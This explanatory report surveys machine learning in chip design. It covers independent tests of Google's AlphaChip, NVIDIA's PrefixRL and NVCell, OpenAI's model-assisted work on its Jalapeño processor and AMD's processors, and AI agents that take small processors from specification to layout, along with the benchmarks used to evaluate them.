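- The group ran 26 experience collectors, the programs that try out placements and record the results for training. Google had run 512, about 20 times as many.
- It used eight graphics processors instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early on all four designs for which it had published full training curves.
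- Its designs used 45 nm and 12 nm processes, whereas Google's used processes below 7 nm, in which wires become congested at lower densities.

### The second UCSD test

Cheng and colleagues answered with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's released program, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and also trained the same code from scratch. They ran 256 collectors and trained for up to 400 iterations, twice the number suggested in Google's instructions. They kept to eight graphics processors because Google's engineers had recommended that set-up and because it processes as much data per training step as the *Nature* experiments did.

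They tested three processor designs in three processes, including the 7 nm research kit ASAP7. The designs were Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Commercial software routed every layout before they measured it. They also strengthened annealing again by running 80 copies of the program in parallel and, at nine points in each run, replacing all the other layouts with copies of the eight best.

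The results for two of the designs in the 7 nm kit were:

| Method | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: total lateness (ns) | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 |
| Annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 |
| Cadence's placer | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 |

On BlackParrot, AlphaChip came last on both measures. On Ariane, it used less wire than the human experts but had more late signals. Annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and had a better proxy score in six. By Cheng and colleagues' count, AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs, taking less than 12 hours per design. Cheng and colleagues conclude that both annealing and people remain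 superior to AlphaChip. The evidence supports this well for people on large designs and for annealing on wire, but the comparison with annealing on timing is mixed.

Some of the timing results are also very noisy. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while ten annealing runs ranged from 37 to 141. A single result of 105 against 141 therefore means little. The averages, 160 for AlphaChip and 94 for annealing, are more informative, although AlphaChip was not pre-trained in these runs.

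AlphaChip also needed more computing than annealing. On BlackParrot in the 7 nm kit, it trained for 58 hours on machines that would cost about $33 an hour to rent, or roughly $1,900 in total. Annealing ran for 10 hours at about $3 an hour, or roughly $31. But even $1,900 is trivial beside the cost of a tape-out, so a chip company would care much more about which layout was better.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the test on the one TSMC 7 nm design that Google has made public, a version of Ariane. Their AlphaChip run got a better proxy score than Google had published for its own, which suggests that they were using AlphaChip correctly. Annealing still produced a layout with 14% less estimated wire than AlphaChip's. They then joined four copies of the design to make a block with 532 macros, since the *Nature* addendum mentions production blocks with more than 500. Annealing took 10 hours on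 this block, compared with 189 for AlphaChip, and needed 12% less wire.

### Did the second test answer Google's objections?

It answered most of them. More computing, longer training and a newer manufacturing process did not change the overall result. Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On the original Ariane in three processes, the program took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. But on the 532-macro block, the program produced a layout only with pre-training.

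Google was right about the starting positions, at least for the newer code. Cheng and colleagues repeated that experiment on the 7 nm Ariane and found that AlphaChip did about as well without the starting positions. The earlier gain of up to 10% came from an older version of the code on a 45 nm design.

The proxy score seems to be a more serious weakness. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good scores and checked whether better scores meant better results after routing. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire and 0.09 for total lateness. Of two layouts picked at random from this set, the one with the better score has less wire about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with poor scores, and they point out that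 machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated targets. Both points are fair, but a designer ultimately has to choose between good layouts.

The BlackParrot results show how the score can mislead. Cheng and colleagues gave congestion and density a weight of 0.5 each, following Google engineers' advice on density, so crowding accounts for most of the score. In the 7 nm kit, the human layout scored 31% worse than AlphaChip's but had 27% less wire and a quarter of the total lateness. Better training cannot fix this, because AlphaChip was trained to improve the score and already had the better one. Google may have tuned the weights for its own chips, in which case the score could work better for them.

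Cheng and colleagues could not repeat Google's comparison because they did not have the TPU blocks, the human layouts of those blocks or Google's original annealing code. They wrote that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code was fully available. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip is fully open-source and includes compiled components only for speed and exact reproduction. They also complain that the UCSD group did not supply the netlists behind its first results despite more than ten requests.

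The second test also left out a newer option in Google's code that uses a better program to place the small cells, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate the method in the *Nature* paper. Google may now use a better method than the one they tested.

The field has long had shared test circuits, and results on them would help. Patrick Madden, a placement researcher at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM that companies can compare results on these circuits while keeping their methods secret. Google and DeepMind did not provide benchmarks of AlphaChip when the magazine asked for them. Google has published results for Ariane and for one set of public contest circuits, but modern public designs are scarce, and Goldie and colleagues argue that the older ones pose different problems.

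On this evidence, AlphaChip can lay out Google's chips about as well as Google's engineers can, and probably faster. Nobody outside Google has shown that it is better than people in general, and on large public designs it has usually been worse.

### Learned placement since AlphaChip

Since 2021, many researchers have proposed other ways to place macros with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues cite eleven such papers and note that all eleven report results only on contest circuits for old processes, without measuring power or timing after routing. It is therefore hard to tell whether any of these methods would improve a commercial chip.

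A public contest in 2026 had a similar limitation. The trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl asked teams to place macros without overlaps in a fixed running time, and ranked them by average proxy cost. Venkat reports in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that the winning team scored 0.9507, but warns that a floorplan can look clean and still fail in detailed routing.

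## Which other chips contain circuits designed by machine learning?

NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors are the clearest case outside Google. They contain nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by a program through trial and error, and NVIDIA's customers have used them since 2022. Machine learning has played a smaller part in far more chips, by choosing the settings of ordinary layout software. OpenAI's models rewrote some of the arithmetic circuits in the Jalapeño chip, which works in the laboratory but had not been publicly reported to be in service by early December 2026. Companies that make the chips or sell the software reported most of the gains, and outsiders can check few of these claims.

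### Settings for the layout software

Engineers used to find good settings for the layout software by running it repeatedly. Synopsys's DSO.ai, launched in 2020, and Cadence's Cerebrus, launched in 2021, search for those settings automatically. The layout software still sets the position of every cell and wire.

Twenty settings with four possible values each give about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a single run on a large block can take a day or more. The search therefore has to learn from very few runs. Both tools rely on reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation, according to the blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). Bayesian optimisation generally works like this:

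1. Run the layout software with a few dozen varied combinations of settings, and measure the power, speed and area of each result.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Run the combinations with the best chance of beating the current best. Some of these have good predictions, and others are so uncertain that they might turn out very well.
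4. Add the new results to the model and repeat until the time or the computing budget runs out.

Chips designed with DSO.ai and Cerebrus are in commercial use. Synopsys announced in February 2023 that customers had taped out 100 commercial designs with DSO.ai. Cerebrus went from 180 tape-outs to more than 1,000 in two years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited in the blog post. All ten of the largest digital-chip customers have adopted Cerebrus.

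The counts are weak evidence of how much the tools help, because they don't include how much of each chip the tool handled or how well the engineers would have done without it. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* reports that many customers find the results merely no worse than manual tuning.

The gains reported for named customers also call for caution. The post credits Cerebrus with 5% less area and 6% less power at MediaTek, which is plausible. It also credits DSO.ai with 12% more performance, 25% less power and 5% less area on Samsung's 2 nm process. But Samsung gave the same three percentages in June 2023 when comparing its 2 nm process with its 3 nm process, so these gains probably come from the new transistors, not the software.

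Even an accurate before-and-after comparison can mislead, because trying many settings improves the result even if the software learns nothing from them. Suppose random changes to the settings make the power vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of 100 random runs would then use about 5% less power than the average run. A fair test would give a random search as many runs as the machine-learning search. Such tests are rare for commercial tools, partly because of the licence terms that Google's engineers also complained about.

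### Adders in NVIDIA's Hopper processors

PrefixRL, a program from NVIDIA, designs the part of an adder that works out the carries. Extra gates can compute the carries in parallel, as in the four-bit adder, and there are a great many ways to arrange them.

For each column, let *g* = *a* AND *b*, which is 1 if the column generates a carry by itself. Let *p* = *a* ⊕ *b*, which is 1 if the column passes on a carry that it receives. A high group of columns H and the low group L next to it can then combine into one group:

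*g* = *g*(H) OR (*p*(H) AND *g*(L))

*p* = *p*(H) AND *p*(L)

The combined group generates a carry if the high part generates one, or if the low part generates one and the high part passes it on. The columns must stay in order, but the designer can group them freely, as (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) equals ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4. A prefix adder is an adder built from such combinations.

An adder with four columns can combine them one at a time, which takes three combinations in three rounds. It can also combine columns 0–1 and 2–3 at the same time and then join the two pairs, which gives the final carry in two rounds but requires a fourth combination to get the carry out of column 2. With 64 columns, there are many more possible designs. The slowest uses 63 combinations in 63 rounds. Two classic fast designs take six rounds each. One uses 192 combinations, and the other uses 321 but doesn't make any gate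 drive many others. The best design depends on how fast the adder has to be and on the factory's cells.

Roy and colleagues (2021), in *PrefixRL*, describe how the program searches these designs. It starts with a known adder, and each move adds or removes one combination. A fixed routine then makes any repairs needed to keep the network a correct adder, so the program cannot produce one that gives wrong sums. Synthesis software turns the network into gates and measures its area and delay. Apart from scaling, the reward for a move is

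reward = *w* × (reduction in area) + (1 − *w*) × (reduction in delay)

Training with a high *w* gives small adders, and a low *w* gives fast ones. The reward uses measurements of a synthesised circuit, so it is much closer to what designers want than AlphaChip's proxy score, but it takes a lot of computation. In a 2022 blog post, NVIDIA said that training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 hours of graphics-processor time, with 256 ordinary processors supporting each graphics processor.

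Roy and colleagues found 64-bit adders with up to 30.2% less area than earlier published designs of the same speed. In the blog post, NVIDIA reported that one of these PrefixRL adders was 25% smaller than an equally fast adder from a leading commercial tool. NVIDIA also reported there that Hopper contains nearly 13,000 machine-designed circuits.

These circuits are a small part of the chip. If each were a 64-bit adder with about 5,000 transistors, together they would have 65 million, less than 0.1% of the 80 billion in a Hopper processor. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the processors used to train such programs. Still, the claim is specific, the method is public, and the chips have been in data centres for years.

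### The shapes of standard cells

NVIDIA's program for laying out standard cells overnight is called NVCell. Ren and Fojtik (2021) described it in a paper of the same name.

A cell's transistors usually sit in two rows. NVCell uses simulated annealing to choose their order, which affects the cell's width because neighbours with a common connection can share a terminal. A genetic algorithm then produces many candidate wirings, keeps the better ones and mixes their features. These wirings often break the factory's rules, such as by including a piece of metal that is too small. Another program repairs them by adding bits of metal. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for leaving fewer violations.

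Ren and Fojtik report that NVCell matched or beat the existing layouts on area for over 90% of the single-row cells in an industrial library. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2022 that NVCell had produced 92% of a library without rule errors and that 12% of the cells were smaller than the human versions. In a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells, the remaining 8% would leave 200 to 240 for people to finish. The main benefit is therefore saved labour. The smaller cells also save some area, which could add up because a chip contains many copies of each common cell. Ren and Fojtik do not name a chip that uses NVCell's layouts, so it is harder to say which products benefit.

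### Radio circuits that people find hard to interpret

In a radio chip, the shape of the metal is part of the circuit. At 60 GHz, a radio wave in the chip's insulating layers is about 2.5 mm long, so a patch of metal a fraction of a millimetre wide can filter or split a signal. Designers normally start with a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

Inverse design starts with the desired behaviour and looks for any shape that produces it. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Princeton University and IIT Madras, did this with a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. A grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ patterns. Simulating the electromagnetic field of each candidate would be far too slow, so the researchers trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict a pattern's behaviour. A search program could then try many patterns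 and arrive at a design in minutes.

The resulting shapes look random, somewhat like a QR code, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, has said that people cannot really understand them. An engineer who cannot see why a shape works also cannot easily see when the neural network's prediction is wrong, so it matters a lot that Karahan and colleagues had circuits made and measured them. They are laboratory chips rather than products. Sengupta has acknowledged that the method also produces designs that do not work and that people still have to weed them out.

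### A code change in Google's TPU

Language models can change the code that describes a circuit. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model proposes many edits to a program, and the system scores each version automatically and uses the best ones as starting points for further edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports applying the system to an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The system removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit's Verilog code. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU.

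Novikov and colleagues write that the change reduced area and power, but that the synthesis software had independently found the same improvement. The change may therefore have made no difference to the finished chip. It does show that a language model could find a valid saving in code that experts had already optimised.

### What OpenAI's models changed in Jalapeño

OpenAI has taken this approach much further in Jalapeño. In *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, Tom's Hardware estimates that the chip's main die measures roughly 840 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

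Since announcing the chip in June 2026, OpenAI has become more specific about what its models did. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible implementations, shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and helping to optimise the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI published a second account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the figures from that account in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026).

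According to that summary, OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. In the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, the model changed the adders, the multipliers, the conversions between number formats and how the work was split across clock cycles. In the matrix unit, it redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. One new multiplier took about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. One new adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

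The savings are smaller for whole units. Shan and colleagues reported in August that, by OpenAI's figures, AI assistance had made the vector unit 8% smaller and the matrix unit 10% smaller. The November figures are 13% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit, and OpenAI says tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. The two figures for the vector unit may measure different things, since the later one covers only standard cells. If standard cells filled about 60% of the unit and memory took up the rest, a 13% saving in cells would be an 8% saving overall.

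The saving is even smaller for the whole chip. If the matrix units occupied a third of the die, or 280 mm², the old circuits would have needed about 31 mm² more, less than 4% of the die. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's notes from an engineering conference, mentions a 56% improvement over a human baseline, but that figure is for one type of multiplier, a small circuit, and not for the whole chip.

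Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described the process as applying large amounts of computing power to components that people had already optimised. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports his estimate that human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, he also said that people could have come up with all of them, and that one was already about twentieth on the engineers' list. The blog post concludes from this that AI only helped to arrange components on the silicon, but according to the November account, the models changed the circuits themselves.

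AI agents also did more routine work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said that engineers started hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that the agents read the logs, looked for the cause of a problem and changed the tools' settings. This resembles what DSO.ai and Cerebrus do, except that a language model directs the search. OpenAI told the conference that it had made major changes to the design up to the day it froze the RTL, which faster checking probably made possible.

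All of this belongs at step 3 of automation. The models made design choices, but people chose the architecture and ran the project.

### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues put the time at about 16 months. Both periods end with the tape-out in November 2025, but they have different starting points. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team. The nine months start with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome. The published dates fit together as follows:

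| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring and design work begins |
| Late 2024 | Concept for the architecture |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run in the laboratory |
| June 2026 | Public announcement |
| August 2026 | First benchmark results |

The date for the first RTL comes from counting back nine months from the tape-out.

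A chip like this typically takes one and a half to two years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware. Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, some six to twelve months less than usual, which is remarkable for a company's first chip. The nine-month figure leaves out the work on the concept, so it isn't comparable with the 18 to 24 months.

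It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Brockman estimated that AI saved weeks on the circuit improvements. The overnight agents may have saved more time, but none of these accounts includes a figure.

Broadcom's contribution is another important reason for the speed. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas. In its June announcement, OpenAI also credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation", which means turning the design into something a factory can make. A third company, Celestica, provided the boards and racks. Broadcom had already built custom chips for Google and others, and it reuses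 much of its own logic from one customer's chip to the next. Reuse may well have saved more time than new software did, as in the roadmap's productivity figures.

Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip tapes out faster than its first. This would be a useful test, although the team will also have more experience by then.

### How well does Jalapeño perform?

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, the GB200 and the GB300, using SemiAnalysis's public benchmark InferenceX. The benchmark measures how quickly and efficiently a system serves a language model, counting work in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

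| Language model | NVIDIA chip | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to NVIDIA | Time to complete a request: Jalapeño / NVIDIA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 / 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 / 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 / 5.31 |

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño produced 104 times as much output per watt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 when both systems had to generate tokens at the GB300's maximum speed for a single user. At that speed the GB300 delivers only about 1% of its peak output per watt, so the comparison is a poor guide to ordinary use.

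OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on NVIDIA's chips, but they did not run the full set of tests. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up. In real use, AI agents work over many turns and with much longer texts, which puts more strain on the rest of the system.

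The main results also leave out a common shortcut, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. When only the GB300 used this shortcut, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrank, but it still did 1.5 times as much work per watt and completed requests 2.2 times as fast, according to ServeTheHome. Jalapeño should gain from the shortcut too. The power comparison may have understated its lead, because OpenAI used the chips' rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but never drew more than 550 for long in these tests.

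The choice of competitor is a bigger problem. NVIDIA's newer Rubin processors use the same manufacturing process and generation of memory as Jalapeño, and they were starting to reach customers in August. When Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the best public results for Rubin, Jalapeño produced more tokens per unit of power, even without the shortcut, but about as many per dollar.

Little of this performance can come from the circuits that the models improved, because a 10% saving in the area of the matrix units cannot make a chip 1.5 times as efficient. The architecture matters more, since each of Jalapeño's core slices has its own nearby portion of the memory and data travels less. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also points to this design, and lists the immature software as a weakness. AI helped with the software too, and for selected parts of GPT-OSS, programs written by AI ran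 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. That speedup comes from better use of the chip rather than from its design.

### Is Jalapeño in use?

In August OpenAI still planned to start deploying Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026. It expected to deploy only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expected most of the chips to be produced at the end of 2027. They also reported that a revised version, with about 25% more performance per watt, was already in the factory.

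As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that Jalapeño's deployment had begun, so for now it counts as a working chip but not as hardware in use.

### OpenAI's changes to AMD's processors

OpenAI's models have also rewritten the RTL of important blocks in the chip designer AMD's flagship graphics processor, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. According to OpenAI's November account, reported by 凤凰网, some blocks improved by up to 14% in power, performance or area. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would usually take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in parts of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

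This is stronger evidence than Jalapeño in one respect, because the starting point was a mature commercial design and AMD had to be confident enough in the new circuits to pay for their manufacture. But "up to 14%" is the best result among several blocks, and a gain for one block will be smaller for the whole processor. OpenAI also has a financial interest in AMD's success. I-Connect007 reported that, under the companies' partnership, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares on set terms.

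## Can AI agents design a whole chip on their own?

AI agents can take a small processor from a written specification to a layout that passes the standard checks, with no human help once started. A startup and a university team each reported doing this in 2026, though neither reported a manufactured chip. Agents are much less reliable on tasks their developers did not set, and they do worst on large projects. Verification is a harder limit, because a design can pass all its tests and still be wrong if the tests are based on a misreading of the specification.

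### The 2023 processor that a program learned from examples

In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented what they called the world's first CPU designed by AI. They used neither a language model nor a written specification. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, describe how a program worked out the circuit from examples of a processor's inputs and correct outputs. (This is a different Cheng from the one who tested AlphaChip.)

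Apart from its storage cells, a processor is a very large Boolean function, in which the input bits determine every output bit. This one has 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. The program builds the circuit for each output bit roughly as follows:

1. Take a random sample of examples and guess that the output is always 0 or always 1.
2. If the sampled outputs disagree, choose the input bit that most improves the guess, and make one branch for the cases where it is 0 and another for the cases where it is 1.
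3. Repeat this in each branch until all the sampled outputs there agree.
4. If two branches give the same outputs on every sampled input, merge them, so that the circuit needs only one copy.

For example, the carry in an adder is 1 when at least two of the bits *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. Suppose the program branches on *a* and then on *b*. If both are 0, the carry is always 0, and if both are 1, it is always 1. If they differ, the carry equals *c*, whichever of them is 1, so those two branches merge. For an adder of two eight-bit numbers, merging and a good choice of branches reduce the diagram from about 65,000 nodes to 139.

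The program produced the processor core in under five hours on 68 servers. A human-designed core with the same behaviour took about 5,000 hours of work. Neither figure includes the rest of the chip or the layout, for which the team used commercial tools. They sent the design to a manufacturer in December 2021. The finished 65 nm chip runs at 300 MHz and can run Linux. On Dhrystone, an old speed test, it performs about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The 80486SX ran at 16 to 33 MHz, so the new chip does at most about a tenth as much work per clock cycle.

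The examples came from old test programs and from a simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set. The program therefore reproduced behaviour that somebody had already defined in full. To get a 600 MHz version with a two-stage pipeline, Cheng and colleagues also had to supply the internal states of a pipelined design.

"Pushing the Limits of Machine Design: Automated CPU Design with AI" emphasizes the size of its search space, which it gives as 10 to the power 10⁵⁴⁰. This number counts the possible truth tables and is a poor guide to difficulty. By the same count, a four-bit adder has about 10³⁸⁵ candidates, yet students build one as an exercise.

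They also aim for the accuracy of commercial processors, about one error in ten trillion. The program compared branches on at most a million samples. If two branches differ on one input in a million, a million random samples have a 37% chance of missing the difference. So few samples cannot establish that level of accuracy, although the processor's ability to run Linux is good evidence that errors are rare.

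The institute has continued this work in its QiMeng project. Its second processor, from 2025, can start more than one instruction per clock cycle. By the group's own comparison, it performs about as well as Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012.

### From 219 words to a layout

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, started from a written specification. The company also gave it the manuals for RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, and a program called Spike, which runs those instructions in software. The resulting processor, VerCore, has five pipeline stages, which fetch an instruction, decode it, execute it, access memory and store the result.

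The agent began with a design proposal, which it kept updating during the project. The proposal covered cases such as an instruction that needs a result another instruction has not finished computing. A second agent reviewed the plan for the multiplier by tracing seven cases through the pipeline, one clock cycle at a time, and found no critical faults but raised two major concerns. The first agent then wrote the Verilog and a test for each module, and moved on only once the module passed.

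Next, the agent ran whole programs on a simulation of the processor and compared the results with Spike's. In one early test, the third value VerCore stored should have been 0x3224 in register 2, but it stored 0x300c in register 5 (0x marks a number in base 16). The agent turned the recording of 403 signals into a table and wrote a short Python script to line up the expected and actual values.

The program had just jumped from address 0x2008 to 0x2020. By the time a pipelined processor carries out a jump, it has already fetched the instructions after it in memory, so it has to discard them, which is called flushing the pipeline. VerCore had failed to discard the instruction at 0x200c, which then wrote to register 5. The agent traced the error to the flush logic and described the fix.

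When all the programs matched Spike, the agent started on speed. The target was 1.6 GHz, or 0.625 nanoseconds per clock cycle. The layout tools reported which signals were late, and the agent changed the RTL and ran the tools again. It designed a fast multiplier in four balanced stages. It also took several versions of the processor through layout to find out how early the pipeline could settle a branch, an instruction that jumps only if some condition holds. The best version loses one clock cycle when a branch is taken, while some others lost two.

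Verkor ended the run after a set amount of computing. VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this with an Intel Celeron laptop processor from around 2011. Their title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the test programs they name are CoreMark and MD5, which computes a kind of checksum.

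The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make the circuit faster, as if the lines ran one after another like ordinary program code. Another time, it tried to add pipeline stages before looking for a simpler fix. Such errors eventually showed up in the timing reports, but they used up time and computing power. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide systems like theirs.

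### A harder task, and the training-data objection

Many RISC-V processors are available online, so the language models behind Design Conductor had probably seen some in training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this objection "specious" in *Design Conductor 2.0*, but they also offer a better answer by giving a newer version of the system a task for which they know of no published hardware.

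The task was to build an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory about the text so far. The agent received the TurboQuant paper, a software version of the method and a one-page brief specifying the FPGA, a 125 MHz clock rate and the number formats. In about 80 hours, the agent worked out an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and placed and routed the design for the FPGA. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units. The FPGA consists of four dies with slow connections between them. The agent fitted the design into three of the dies and kept crossings between them to a minimum.

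This is good evidence that agents can do more than reproduce whole designs they have seen. It is weaker evidence that they don't copy the parts, since blocks such as floating-point adders are common in public code, and it doesn't show how much VerCore drew on existing processors. But engineers also reuse familiar blocks, so a chip company would mainly want to know whether an agent can combine them into something new. The agent did this with VerCore, at least in simulation.

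The agent checked each module against a Python reference. It also simulated the whole system with data from all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but only with texts of 64 tokens because Verkor had few simulation servers. Real texts often run to thousands of tokens. The circuit's results differed slightly from the reference, and the agent had to trace every discrepancy because any might have been a bug. Most came from deliberate rounding, but one came from a fault in the unit that computes exponentials, and the agent replaced the unit's formula with a more accurate one. The brief postponed connecting a physical FPGA, so the accelerator had not yet run on hardware.

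Krishna and colleagues report several weaknesses in the system. When asked a simple question, such as how many floating-point units the design had, the system could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code before giving the answer it already had. It sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock rate, or proposed complex changes to the RTL when a small change to the layout script would do. Human review is now the main bottleneck.

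### Other designs by agents

Most research systems cover less of the process. Of the systems listed in the survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), only ChatEDA's main job is to take a design from RTL to a final layout.

The second team to go from a specification to a layout is at the University of Science and Technology of China. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's agent turned a plain-English description into a layout for a RISC-V processor with memory, a timer and connections for other devices. The layout has 224,181 standard cells and covers 5.42 mm². The agent worked through 16 planning sessions and fixed 12 recorded problems, including errors in the start-up program. The routing software cut layout-rule violations from 82,385 to zero.

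The layout passed all the physical checks, but its 25 MHz target was very easy to meet. A clock cycle at that rate lasts 40 nanoseconds, and the slowest signal arrived almost 24 nanoseconds before the deadline. Wang and colleagues write that nobody has manufactured the chip yet and that it still needs testing in silicon.

People stayed more involved in a University of Tokyo project that produced a much more capable processor. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had agents develop a very simple core into one that can start three instructions per cycle and run them out of order. On an FPGA board, it scored 5.61 on CoreMark per megahertz, while VerCore's score works out at 2.2. The new core scored 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source core designed by people, but used more than twice as much of the FPGA's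 logic. These comparisons are rough because the memory and compiler settings differed.

They also mention that ChatCPU, a platform on which a language model helps design and check processors, had already taken a RISC-V processor to tape-out.

### How well do agents do on tasks that others set?

Benchmarks give every system the same tasks, unlike demonstrations, which developers choose themselves. Wong's specification-to-layout test comes closest to covering the whole job, and only a quarter of the final digital designs qualified. Other benchmarks cover parts of the job and help show where the failures occur.

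Early benchmarks tested models on single modules. Zang and colleagues compare judging a model by such exercises to judging an aircraft engineer by their paper planes. NVIDIA's *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) is harder. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems of 13 kinds, including writing tests and finding bugs, and 783 passed quality checks. In June 2025 the best models solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt, but newer models have very likely done better.

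Scores on this benchmark are easy to misread because some papers use only part of it. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) uses 302 of the 783 problems. Those it leaves out include 187 on writing tests and formal properties and 166 that require an agent to use tools, which are the most relevant to whether agents can work alone. *Arch* (2026) uses 287 of those 302.

Repairing bugs in real projects is closer to an engineer's daily work. Cui, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HWE-Bench*, collected 417 bugs that people had once fixed in six open-source hardware projects. An agent received a description of the bug and the whole project, and had up to six hours to repair it. The project's own simulation tools then checked the repair. Of the seven models tested in April 2026, GPT-5.4 did best with 70.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 68.1%. GPT-5.4's score depended heavily on the project:

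| Project | Type of design | Bugs | Repaired by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Processor core | 35 | 97.1% |
| Caliptra | Security block | 16 | 93.8% |
| Ibex | Small processor core | 35 | 91.4% |
| XiangShan | High-performance processor | 54 | 68.5% |
| OpenTitan | Complete security chip | 245 | 64.1% |
| Rocket Chip | Generator of processor systems | 32 | 62.5% |

Rocket Chip has the least code of the six, so size alone does not explain the pattern. Cui and colleagues attribute it to how many modules a bug involves and how far the symptom is from the cause. In Ibex, for example, agents kept editing the controller, where an error message appeared, although the fault was in the stage that fetches instructions. In OpenTitan, several agents repaired the RTL correctly but did not update the matching register description in another file. Forty-five of the bugs were not repaired by any model.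 The original fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the scores.

GPT-5.4 cost about $1.81 per bug. At that price, an agent that repairs seven bugs in ten is very useful to an engineer who checks its work. It is much less useful unattended, because it would have only about a 3% chance of repairing every bug in a project with ten such bugs.

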